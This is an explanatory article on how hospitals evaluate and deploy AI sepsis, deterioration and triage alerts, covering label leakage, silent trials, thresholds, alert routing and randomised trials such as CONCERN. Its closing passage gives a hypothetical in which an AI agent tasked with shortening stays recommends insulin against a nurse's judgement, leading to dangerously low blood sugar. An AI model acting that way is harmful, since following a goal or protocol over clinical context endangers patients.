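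*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an earlier study with Wong as lead author, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. It used a stricter definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria and counted only scores from before onset. The AUROC fell to 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6 on the model's 100-point scale, within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

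- The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total.
- It caught 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709.
- Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

The researchers also examined how often the model would have added to ordinary care. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the model would probably have identified these 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic also said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses.

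Epic was right that a hospital should choose a threshold that suits the people who will respond to the alerts. But at the threshold Michigan used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and raising it to reduce false alerts would have missed even more. Even at that threshold, finding those 183 patients would have required flagging 6,971, or 38 for each one. That might be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes and the delay would have been dangerous, but it is a much weaker result than the developer's AUROC suggests.

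### When a model reads the clinician's mind

Suppose a physician examines the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia at seven in the evening, suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. The antibiotic order is one of the model's inputs, and the model's score passes the threshold 15 minutes later. At nine, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A standard test would credit the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the physician suspected sepsis before the score passed the threshold.

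In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing of the scores matters. They evaluated Epic's original model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They did this three times, using each patient's highest score up to a different cut-off time. The strictest test used only scores up to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that staff often order when they suspect sepsis).

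| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows use the same model and patients. Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance and flagged only one in five of those who developed sepsis. In 84.8% of hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria, so under the usual cut-off the model's results can often benefit from a clinician's suspicion.

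Part of the drop also occurs because the chart contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after treatment began, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is therefore hard for any model, and the performance of Epic's original model probably fell further because it relied on clinicians' actions.

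An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model had reported fewer deaths and faster antibiotics. Those reports are about what happens to patients, which is a separate question from whether the model recognised sepsis before their physicians did.

Developers can try to prevent the problem by removing inputs that reveal the answer. The German team removed what it called "leaking features", which included information that typically appears only after the condition begins or after clinicians suspect it. This depends on someone recognising every such input. A lactate result is obvious, but the chart also shows when a nurse starts checking a patient every 30 minutes. A hospital should therefore repeat the test with predictions made before treatment, even if the vendor says it has removed these inputs.

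### Has the revised model fixed these problems?

Epic's revised model uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had done this. Their study included 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of which involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. To make the systems comparable, they found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

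| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Septic patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The revised model did better than the original at all four. On the same patients, the original had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. The revised model still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Among the septic patients it identified, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

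The sensitivity is less impressive in light of the table's last column. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the patient has no result for a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30.1% of all patients with sepsis at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total (0.60 × 0.699). A hospital with a slow laboratory can expect a similar gap.

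The results also call for caution because the alerts were already live. An alert may prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert appears correct partly because it led to the sepsis label. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed at its historical level, which suggests that this effect was small. But every site had already used the original model's alerts, so the historical labels may have been affected in the same way.

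Dutta and colleagues avoided this difficulty because staff at Mass General Brigham never saw the scores. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. They report "no significant degradation" before clinical recognition, which seems too generous given that drop. The evidence is mixed, though, because a summary of the model's precision across all thresholds improved under the same restriction. The revised model's 0.75 is still far higher than the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for the original, although the two studies used different hospitals and definitions.

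### Running the model silently

A test on old records can make a model look better than it is because the records are more complete than they were at the time of care. For example, if a nurse took a blood sample at six and the result came back at eight, a database that stores only the collection time would give the model the result two hours early. Staff also correct charts after the fact. In a silent trial, the model has only what is in the live record at that moment. *AI as an intervention*, an article on validating medical AI, notes that such trials can measure how a model behaves when conditions differ from those of its training, without affecting clinical decisions.

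The trial at Mass General Brigham is a good example of the procedure. The hospital system trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. From March to August 2024, the software calculated a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored it where clinicians couldn't see it. Nobody changed the model or its settings in that period. The researchers then applied the three sepsis definitions and compared the results with the stored scores.

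The number of patients with the condition determines how long a trial has to last. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, 2,000 patients will include about 40 cases. An observed sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be below 70%. With 20,000 patients and 400 cases, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. A small hospital might need a year or more to collect 400 cases, and could instead combine its data with those of similar hospitals that use the same model.

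A silent trial also shows how much work the alerts would create. Duke Regional Hospital in North Carolina was preparing to introduce a model that predicts general deterioration in the next 12 hours. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, the software logged 119 notifications across five units from January to March 2026, or about 1.3 a day in total. The team was comparing the notifications with emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and deaths. It planned to base the alert thresholds on these results and on how many patients the responding nurses could see.

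A silent trial cannot show whether staff would respond to alerts or whether a response would help. It can also be impractical for a hospital that already relies on an older model. Wong and colleagues write that silent testing of both versions would have been ideal but wasn't feasible, because the sites depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in this position can still run the new model silently while the old one sends alerts, as long as evaluators keep in mind that the old alerts affect treatment.

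### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Take 1,000 patients of whom 2%, or 20, develop sepsis. A model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of them. Suppose its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone, is 90%. It then wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. The PPV is 16 out of 114, or 14%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

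where prevalence is the share of patients who have or develop the condition. A specificity of 90% sounds high, but because 98% of the patients don't have sepsis, even a small error rate among them outweighs the true alerts.

Now suppose the hospital raises the threshold, which lowers the sensitivity to 60% and raises the specificity to 96%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 16 | 12 |
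| Patients with sepsis missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | 39 |
| PPV | 14% | 24% |

For every 1,000 patients, the higher threshold produces 59 fewer false alerts but misses four more patients with sepsis. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the hospital saves almost ten hours of nursing time on false alerts. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what the nurses would do with that time and how soon someone would notice the four patients without an alert.

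A decision curve makes this judgement explicit. The hospital states the lowest risk, t, at which it would want staff to check a patient. If it would accept 19 false alerts to find one case, t is 5%, and if it would accept only nine, t is 10%. The model's net benefit is then

TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and N the number of patients. At t = 5%, the lower threshold is worth 10.8 true alerts per 1,000 patients after subtracting the cost of the false ones, and the higher threshold 9.9. At t = 10%, the order reverses, to 5.1 and 7.7. The two are equal when one missed case is as bad as about 15 false alerts. Dutta and colleagues drew such curves for Epic's revised model and found a benefit only when they assumed that false alerts cost little.

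Their silent trial also measured the trade-off between catching sepsis and raising false alerts. At a score of 9, the model caught 82.4% of the patients with sepsis but flagged 21.2% of all encounters, with a PPV of 11.4%. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. It caught 69.4% of the septic patients with a PPV of 19.5%, but more than a third of the admitted patients reached it. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so a hospital can't eliminate most false alerts just by raising the threshold.

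Writing down targets before seeing a model's results helps readers see what was given up if the model falls short of them. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department whose written target was a sensitivity of 80% with about 7.2% false positives. An earlier tool had produced so many false alerts that clinicians stopped paying attention, so the team chose a threshold that would limit false alerts and accepted a sensitivity of 76%.

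### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of the figures so far treat each patient as one result, but the model may produce a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses receive individual alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared results per patient with results per prediction. They ran Epic's revised model silently for 31,951 hospitalisations, without training it on local patients, and used a threshold of 25.

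Measured per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues then checked each stay hour by hour to see whether a recent high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-patient figure makes the model look better than it is because the researchers have to choose one score to represent each patient. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier didn't count. For the others, they took the highest score of the stay. The median stay for these patients was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

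The right way to count depends on how the hospital will use the alert. The per-patient PPV is relevant for putting patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, but the chance of sepsis in the next few hours matters more if the alert calls a nurse to come immediately. Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to catch one at any time in the stay.

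Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after the first. This reduces interruptions, but it can also block an important alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alerts in patients who later develop sepsis block the warnings closer to onset. A silent trial should therefore include the muting rule that the hospital intends to use.

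### Checking groups of patients separately

An overall result can conceal poor performance in one group. The Tufts results for different ages are a striking example:

| Age group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest, under about 34 | 0.87 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| Middle | 0.86 | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Oldest, over 69 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 67.8% |

The model ranked patients by sepsis risk most accurately in the youngest group, yet it missed almost two thirds of the sepsis cases in that group. The youngest patients' scores were mostly low, so few reached a threshold that suits older people. Among the oldest patients, the model caught a larger share of cases but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Only 54 of the youngest patients had sepsis, so the exact sensitivity for that group is uncertain, but the difference between the age groups is large.

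Comparing only AUROCs between groups is not enough. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. A hospital that uses one threshold for everybody also needs to know the sensitivity and the number of false alerts in each group at that threshold.

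A model's accuracy also depends on where it is used. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues suggest that patients with sepsis are harder to pick out in intensive care because almost everyone there has abnormal vital signs and a high risk. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the original model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A large cancer centre should therefore not rely on results from a community hospital.

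### Testing a triage tool

The most convenient reference standard for a triage tool is the urgency level the nurse assigned, since every emergency visit has one. But nurses assign that level quickly, before most test results are available, and two experienced nurses may disagree about the same patient. A tool trained to reproduce nurses' levels will also reproduce their mistakes.

Agreement with nurses can be a misleading measure of a triage tool. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arrivals turn out to be critically ill, and nurses underrated the urgency of 15 of them. A tool that always matches the nurses' ratings scores 100% for agreement but leaves the same 15 people waiting. A tool that moves ten of them up the queue and changes nothing else is better, yet it scores only 99%. Agreement is even less informative when nurses can see the tool's suggestion before they choose, because some will accept it.

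Evaluators compare the triage level a model suggests with what happened to the patient. Suitable outcomes include death, admission to intensive care, emergency surgery or a life-saving treatment, such as a breathing tube, within a set number of hours. Under-triage means giving too low a priority to a patient who has such an outcome, and over-triage means giving a high priority to someone who didn't need it.

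Under-triage and over-triage rates depend on which patients the evaluator divides by. If a tool places 40 of 50 critically ill patients in the two most urgent levels, along with 190 of the other 950 patients, its under-triage rate is 20% (10/50). Its over-triage rate is also 20% if the evaluator divides by all patients who were not critically ill (190/950), but 83% if the evaluator divides by everyone in the two urgent levels (190/230). Two vendors could therefore report over-triage rates of 20% and 83% for equally good tools.

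Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of whether a triage level was correct. Admission to intensive care depends partly on whether a bed is free, and successful treatment can hide how urgent a case was. For example, if a nurse correctly assigns triage level 2 to a patient with a severe allergic reaction and prompt adrenaline stops the reaction, the patient may go home that evening and count as over-triaged. Chart reviewers can recognise such cases, so it makes sense to have them read a sample of the apparent errors.

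A single diagnosis is too narrow a standard for testing a triage model. Dutta and colleagues, who were not testing a triage tool, reported sepsis by level on the Emergency Severity Index, where level 1 is the most urgent. Of 4,669 emergency patients with a recorded level from 1 to 4 who met the Sepsis-3 definition, 1,768 (38%) had been in level 3 or 4. The 38% is not an under-triage rate, because some of those patients became septic only hours after triage. Only about 5% of the patients in levels 1 and 2 had sepsis, but many of the rest will have needed urgent care for something else, such as a heart attack or a serious injury.

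Like a sepsis model, a triage tool needs a silent trial. The software should calculate its suggestion from the information available when the nurse finishes triage, and store it without showing it to staff. The evaluators can then focus on patients for whom the tool and the nurse disagreed, since only those patients would have been given a different priority. If the tool would have moved 100 patients up the queue and five of them turned out to be critically ill, the department also has to consider who would have waited longer behind the other 95.

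### Deciding whether to go live

A vendor's figures are a poor basis for deciding whether and how to use a model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled independent tests of several Epic models, mostly first versions, and found AUROCs that were lower and far more variable than those Epic reported. Epic's figures for the revised sepsis model have held up better, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests and 0.82 to 0.92 in tests by Wong and colleagues. But Michigan could not have derived its threshold of 14 from these figures, nor Emory its threshold of 37.

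The governance committee can approve a model for only some of the uses the vendor proposes. Results like those at Mass General Brigham might justify alerts in the emergency department but not in intensive care. A hospital could also set a high threshold for messages to a nurse's phone and a lower one for a list that a specialist team reviews twice a shift. If the model mostly flags patients whom physicians are already treating, the hospital may do better to spend the money on more nurses or faster laboratory results.

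For hospitals that still use Epic's original model, the alternative to the revised version is the alerts they already have, rather than no alerts. The evidence favours the revised version, provided that they train it on their own patients and choose a new threshold. Carrying over the old threshold of 6 would be a mistake, because at Mass General Brigham even a score of 9 on the revised model flagged one encounter in five.

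## Who answers an alert, and do patients benefit?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. Suppose the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia passes the hospital's threshold for sepsis risk at nine in the evening. A nurse can examine her but usually needs a prescriber's order before giving her antibiotics, unless a standing protocol covers the treatment. The hospital's choice of who receives the alert first therefore also determines how many calls are needed before treatment starts.

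### Four routes from alert to treatment

The bedside nurse is usually closest to the patient and can tell whether she looks worse than an hour ago. But after an alert, the nurse has to find a physician, describe the findings and wait for orders. If the physician is busy admitting someone else, an alert at nine may not lead to antibiotics until half past ten. Some systems add a step before the nurse can respond. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania where the software sends alerts to the ward's nursing station, so someone there has to notice the alert and make sure the right nurse hears about it.

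A physician who receives the alert can order treatment immediately, but may be covering several wards and may not have seen the patient for hours. A careful physician will phone the nurse or walk to the ward first, which interrupts the nurse anyway, but one in a hurry may order treatment based only on the number displayed.

Alerting both the nurse and the physician saves a call, but two people then read the same chart, and they may try to reach each other at the same time. Each may also assume the other is responding to the alert. A hospital that alerts both therefore has to specify who goes to the bedside and how soon.

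The remaining option is to send alerts to a nurse who screens them for the whole hospital. Staff at Duke, in North Carolina, had learned to dismiss the pop-ups from an earlier sepsis system, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Duke's developers therefore sent the alerts from their new model, Sepsis Watch, to rapid response nurses, who normally respond to worsening patients anywhere in the hospital. These nurses then informed the physicians.

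Having a central nurse screen alerts reduces the work on the wards, but it takes nursing time and can miss patients with sepsis. Suppose a model produces 80 alerts a day, 10 of them for patients with sepsis. The nurse reads each chart, dismisses 50 alerts and passes on 30, including 9 of the 10 true ones. Ward staff have 50 fewer alerts to check, but the nurse has dismissed one patient with sepsis without seeing her. At five minutes per chart, the screening takes almost seven hours a day.

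The hospital gains less if ward staff must check every alert anyway. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems.

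Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate. If it is right, these alerts have a much higher PPV than the sepsis models in the tests described earlier, yet Mitchell says his colleagues still have trouble trusting them.

A hospital can combine these routes by having the software pass an unanswered alert to the next person, perhaps from the bedside nurse to the charge nurse after ten minutes and then to the physician. This protects the patient when her nurse is busy in another room. But more people also receive false alerts, especially on the busiest shifts, when nurses are slowest to answer.

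### What randomised trials have found

Patients who receive a response to an alert differ in many ways from those who don't. Random assignment is the best way to separate the alert's effect from these differences, because only chance determines which patients or wards get the alert.

Two early trials had disappointing results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, so the model was identifying patients in real danger. But sending the alerts to the nurse manager did not change the share of flagged patients who died or went to intensive care. This may be partly because a nurse manager still has to tell the bedside nurse, who then has to call a physician.

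*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) tested a more direct approach, sending alerts to a rapid response team. These alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care either. Patients in the alert group stayed in hospital for an average of 8.4 days, compared with 9.4 in the control group (P = 0.038). The shorter stay could be a real benefit, but the trial measured several outcomes, so one modest difference could easily be due to chance.

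*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital warning and monitoring systems. It groups the systems into software that applies fixed rules, models fitted to patient data, and devices that measure vital signs continuously. None of the three clearly reduced deaths or transfers to intensive care, and Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in every comparison.

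For fitted models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (below 1 means lower odds with the alerts). The 95% interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the data are compatible with anything from 39% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. The estimate comes from only two trials, CoMET, published in 2026, and the one with the rapid response team.

CoMET shows how difficult these trials are to run. Some beds displayed the patient's risk and others did not, but clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds with a display. This could make the display look harmful even if it helped. It also suggests that clinicians valued the display, although that is not evidence that it saved lives.

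The results for rule-based software are only slightly clearer. Yin and colleagues ran a second analysis that added SCREEN, a 2025 trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards, which had found lower mortality. The odds ratio for death fell from 0.91 to 0.86, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.41. With so few trials, the calculation has to allow for large differences between hospitals, so one favourable trial does not establish whether the software would reduce deaths at another hospital.

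Two emergency department trials measured whether sepsis alerts lead to faster antibiotics. Combined, they suggest an 11% shorter time to treatment, but the interval runs from 49% shorter to 56% longer. In one trial, the software also notified a pharmacist, which could shorten the wait for the drug after the physician orders it. That trial can't separate the alert's effect from the pharmacist's.

### CONCERN, which turns nurses' charting into a warning

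The most encouraging result comes from a trial of the CONCERN early warning system, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. CONCERN calculates a new risk score every hour from how often and when nurses assess a patient, which can show that a nurse is worried, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Clinicians see the score as green, yellow or red, Liu writes in a JournalFeed summary of the trial.

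CONCERN may tell a nurse little that she does not already know, so its main value is probably to her colleagues. Nurses record their concerns throughout the EHR, for example in flowsheet comments, but others rarely view these entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Epic's original sepsis model gave physicians poor early warning partly because it relied on their own orders. CONCERN also relies on what clinicians do, but a physician may not already know that a nurse is worried.

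Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia who led the work, describes the design in a talk (Rossetti (2026), in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*). Between October 2020 and October 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals to use CONCERN or continue usual care. The 37 CONCERN units treated 33,024 patients and the other 37 treated 27,869. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and those receiving only comfort care.

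In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on the CONCERN units and 0.95% on the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, or roughly 180 deaths compared with 265. Liu reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death at any given moment. This is a very large effect for a coloured marker on a screen, and two of the trial's other results are reasons for caution.

Rossetti's talk lists a reduction in length of stay of more than half a day, but the researchers have since published a correction. Yin and colleagues give the corrected figure as a 4% shorter stay, with an interval from 1% to 7%. For a patient who would otherwise stay five days, 4% is about five hours.

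The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the negative outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. Yin and colleagues report that there were more of them with CONCERN. Rossetti now presents this increase as a benefit, because the system "enabled timely ICU transfer". That explanation is plausible, since early transfer may help a patient survive, and it fits the lower mortality. But the increase still went against the trial's stated aim.

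Rossetti supports it with an analysis of 54 patients on the CONCERN units whose score had worsened in the 48 hours before an unexpected transfer to intensive care. All of those who died had been transferred at least 36 hours after the score changed, and each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. If that held for ten hours, the odds would be almost 12 times as high (1.28¹⁰), which is hard to believe for patients in general. The delays were not randomized, so patients who moved late may have had different illnesses from those who moved early.

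Despite these problems, CONCERN is better evidence than the many comparisons without random assignment. It randomly assigned 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, which is less reliable because a few units with unusually good or bad results can affect the total. Rossetti is also an inventor on a patent application for the technology. A second trial, run by other researchers, would show whether the effect on deaths is similarly large elsewhere.

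### What other comparisons can show

Before these trials, much of the optimism about AI sepsis alerts came from studies without random assignment. A well-known example is the evaluation of TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. The American Medical Association reports that, among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours earlier than the rest. Clinicians had dismissed the other patients' alerts, confirmed them later or never responded.

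The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a physician who confirms an alert quickly may already suspect sepsis and be about to order antibiotics. The study therefore shows that quick responses to the alert went together with quick treatment, but not how much later those patients would have received antibiotics without TREWS. Smithsonian Magazine also reports that Suchi Saria, the researcher behind TREWS, was chief executive of the company developing it and had a financial stake in its success.

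At UC San Diego Health, early sepsis alerts were wrong almost all the time, according to UC San Diego's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. Researchers there later developed a better model, COMPOSER, and reported fewer deaths among patients with sepsis after its introduction. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, new staff, sepsis training or a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

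*Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a smaller study in which Evans and colleagues compared two wards before and after they introduced pager alerts. On one ward, deaths fell while transfers to intensive care and lengths of stay increased. There were no differences on the other ward. The first ward's results alone might have persuaded a hospital to buy the system.

This kind of comparison is stronger when it includes a silent period before launch, with alerts hidden from staff, because the same model scores patients in both periods. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (2025) compared patients whose scores passed a threshold during the silent period with similar patients after the alerts went live. On general wards, the share who started oxygen soon after a moderate alarm rose from 3.9% in the silent period to 9.4% in the same season with alerts on.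 The share of ward patients who stayed nine days or longer fell from 26.9% to 24.7%. Long stays in intensive care did not change significantly.

The rise in oxygen use is good evidence that staff responded to the alerts, but it doesn't show that all of those patients needed oxygen. The shorter stays could still have another cause.

Researchers can also compare two groups of patients over the same months. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports a study of 2,740 patients on four units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The software generated alerts for both groups but delivered them to care teams for only one. Patients in that group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. Differences between years can't explain these results, but without random assignment the two groups may have differed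 in their patients or staff.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from January 2026, has a more serious problem in how it grouped patients. It covers 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 of which triggered an alert. Clinicians could decide whether to respond. The researchers put patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "AI-guided" group and everyone else in the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests on the ward were about half as common in the AI-guided group, and deaths were also less common.

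Patients had to survive until a physician arrived to be counted in the group with better outcomes. Someone whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert, before a physician arrived, would count as a usual-care patient. Clinicians may also have responded less to patients they expected to die regardless of treatment. Either problem could make responding to alerts look more effective than it was.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, VITAL-MD, that should avoid this bias. Groups such as wards or hospitals all start with usual care and switch to the alerts in a random order (a stepped-wedge design). At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, a South Korean medical AI company, so it matters that the team published its plan before the results.

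### How often staff ignore alerts, and whether they are right

Alert fatigue means that staff who receive many alerts, most of them false, respond to fewer of them or respond more slowly. The pop-ups that Duke's staff learned to dismiss are a typical case. Hospitals can easily count dismissed alerts, but the count alone doesn't show whether staff should have responded to them.

In the Korean study, clinicians did not reassess or treat 1,497 of the 2,906 flagged patients (51.5%) within 24 hours.

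| | Response within 24 hours | No response within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |

Of the patients without a response, 98% did not have a cardiac arrest on the ward, but this group also had 31 of the 46 arrests (67%) among flagged patients. A hospital could correctly use the first figure to show that its staff have good judgement about which alerts to leave alone, and the second to show that they ignore dangerous ones.

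Neither figure measures how many arrests a response would have prevented. Some of the 31 patients may have had an arrest before anyone could reach them, and others may have had one that no treatment could have prevented. Cardiac arrest is also a narrow measure, because a patient who spent an extra week in hospital after late antibiotics would count among the 98%.

To learn whether dismissals were justified, a hospital has to review charts from a random sample of dismissed alerts. Reviewers should first read only what the clinician could have known at the time, because knowing that a patient died makes a dismissal look careless. Suppose a nurse sees a patient with pneumonia at nine, finds her lucid with normal blood pressure, and dismisses the alert. By midnight the patient is confused and her blood pressure has fallen. The dismissal may have been reasonable, and the hospital's mistake could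 be that nobody planned to check on her again before midnight.

Alerts that give better information may help staff decide which ones to dismiss. For example, a nurse can check "breathing rate up from 16 to 28 since noon" in a minute, but can't do the same with "risk 13%." Saria told Scientific American that clinicians won't use a tool they can't understand, and the article argues that alerts should identify the signals that triggered them. According to the AMA, the TREWS researchers thought clinicians adopted the system because it showed which factors were behind an alert.

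Some uses of a risk score don't require an interruption. CHARTwatch is a Canadian system that sends alerts about deterioration. Charge nurses and bedside nurses used its risk information to monitor patients and decide who should care for them, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. A charge nurse who knows that three patients are at high risk can avoid giving all three to the same nurse, which can be useful even if only one of them gets worse.

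### When a protocol turns an alert into an instruction

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one to Scientific American. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's computer system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

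Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove extra fluid, and Hart warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on a specific case, and that the hospital sees AI as one of many tools that support rather than replace its care teams' expertise and judgement. The account of the case comes from Hart, and nobody can know how the fluids would have affected the patient. Some dialysis patients with sepsis need fluids, which is one reason to have a clinician examine them first.

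The alert may well have been correct. If the woman had sepsis, an evaluator would count it as a true positive, which would raise the model's PPV. The dispute was about how to respond. The software flagged possible sepsis, and the protocol turned that into an order for fluids, which did not suit a patient with failed kidneys. A more accurate sepsis model would have triggered the same order.

The hospital can design the step between alert and treatment so that nurses can question an alert within the protocol. For example, the protocol could require a nurse to examine the patient within ten minutes, look for kidney failure or heart failure, and call a physician before giving fluids if either is present. A nurse in Hart's position would then be following the protocol when she held back the fluids. Under the protocol Hart describes, his only option was to refuse an instruction from a colleague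 in charge.

Rossetti gives a hypothetical example with even higher stakes. A protocol calls for a patient to receive insulin with a meal, but the meal is late. Because insulin without food can cause dangerously low blood sugar, the nurse withholds it and gives the patient some crackers. An AI agent that the hospital has assigned to shorten stays finds no insulin dose in the chart and, following the protocol, recommends that a resident physician give one. The resident does, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

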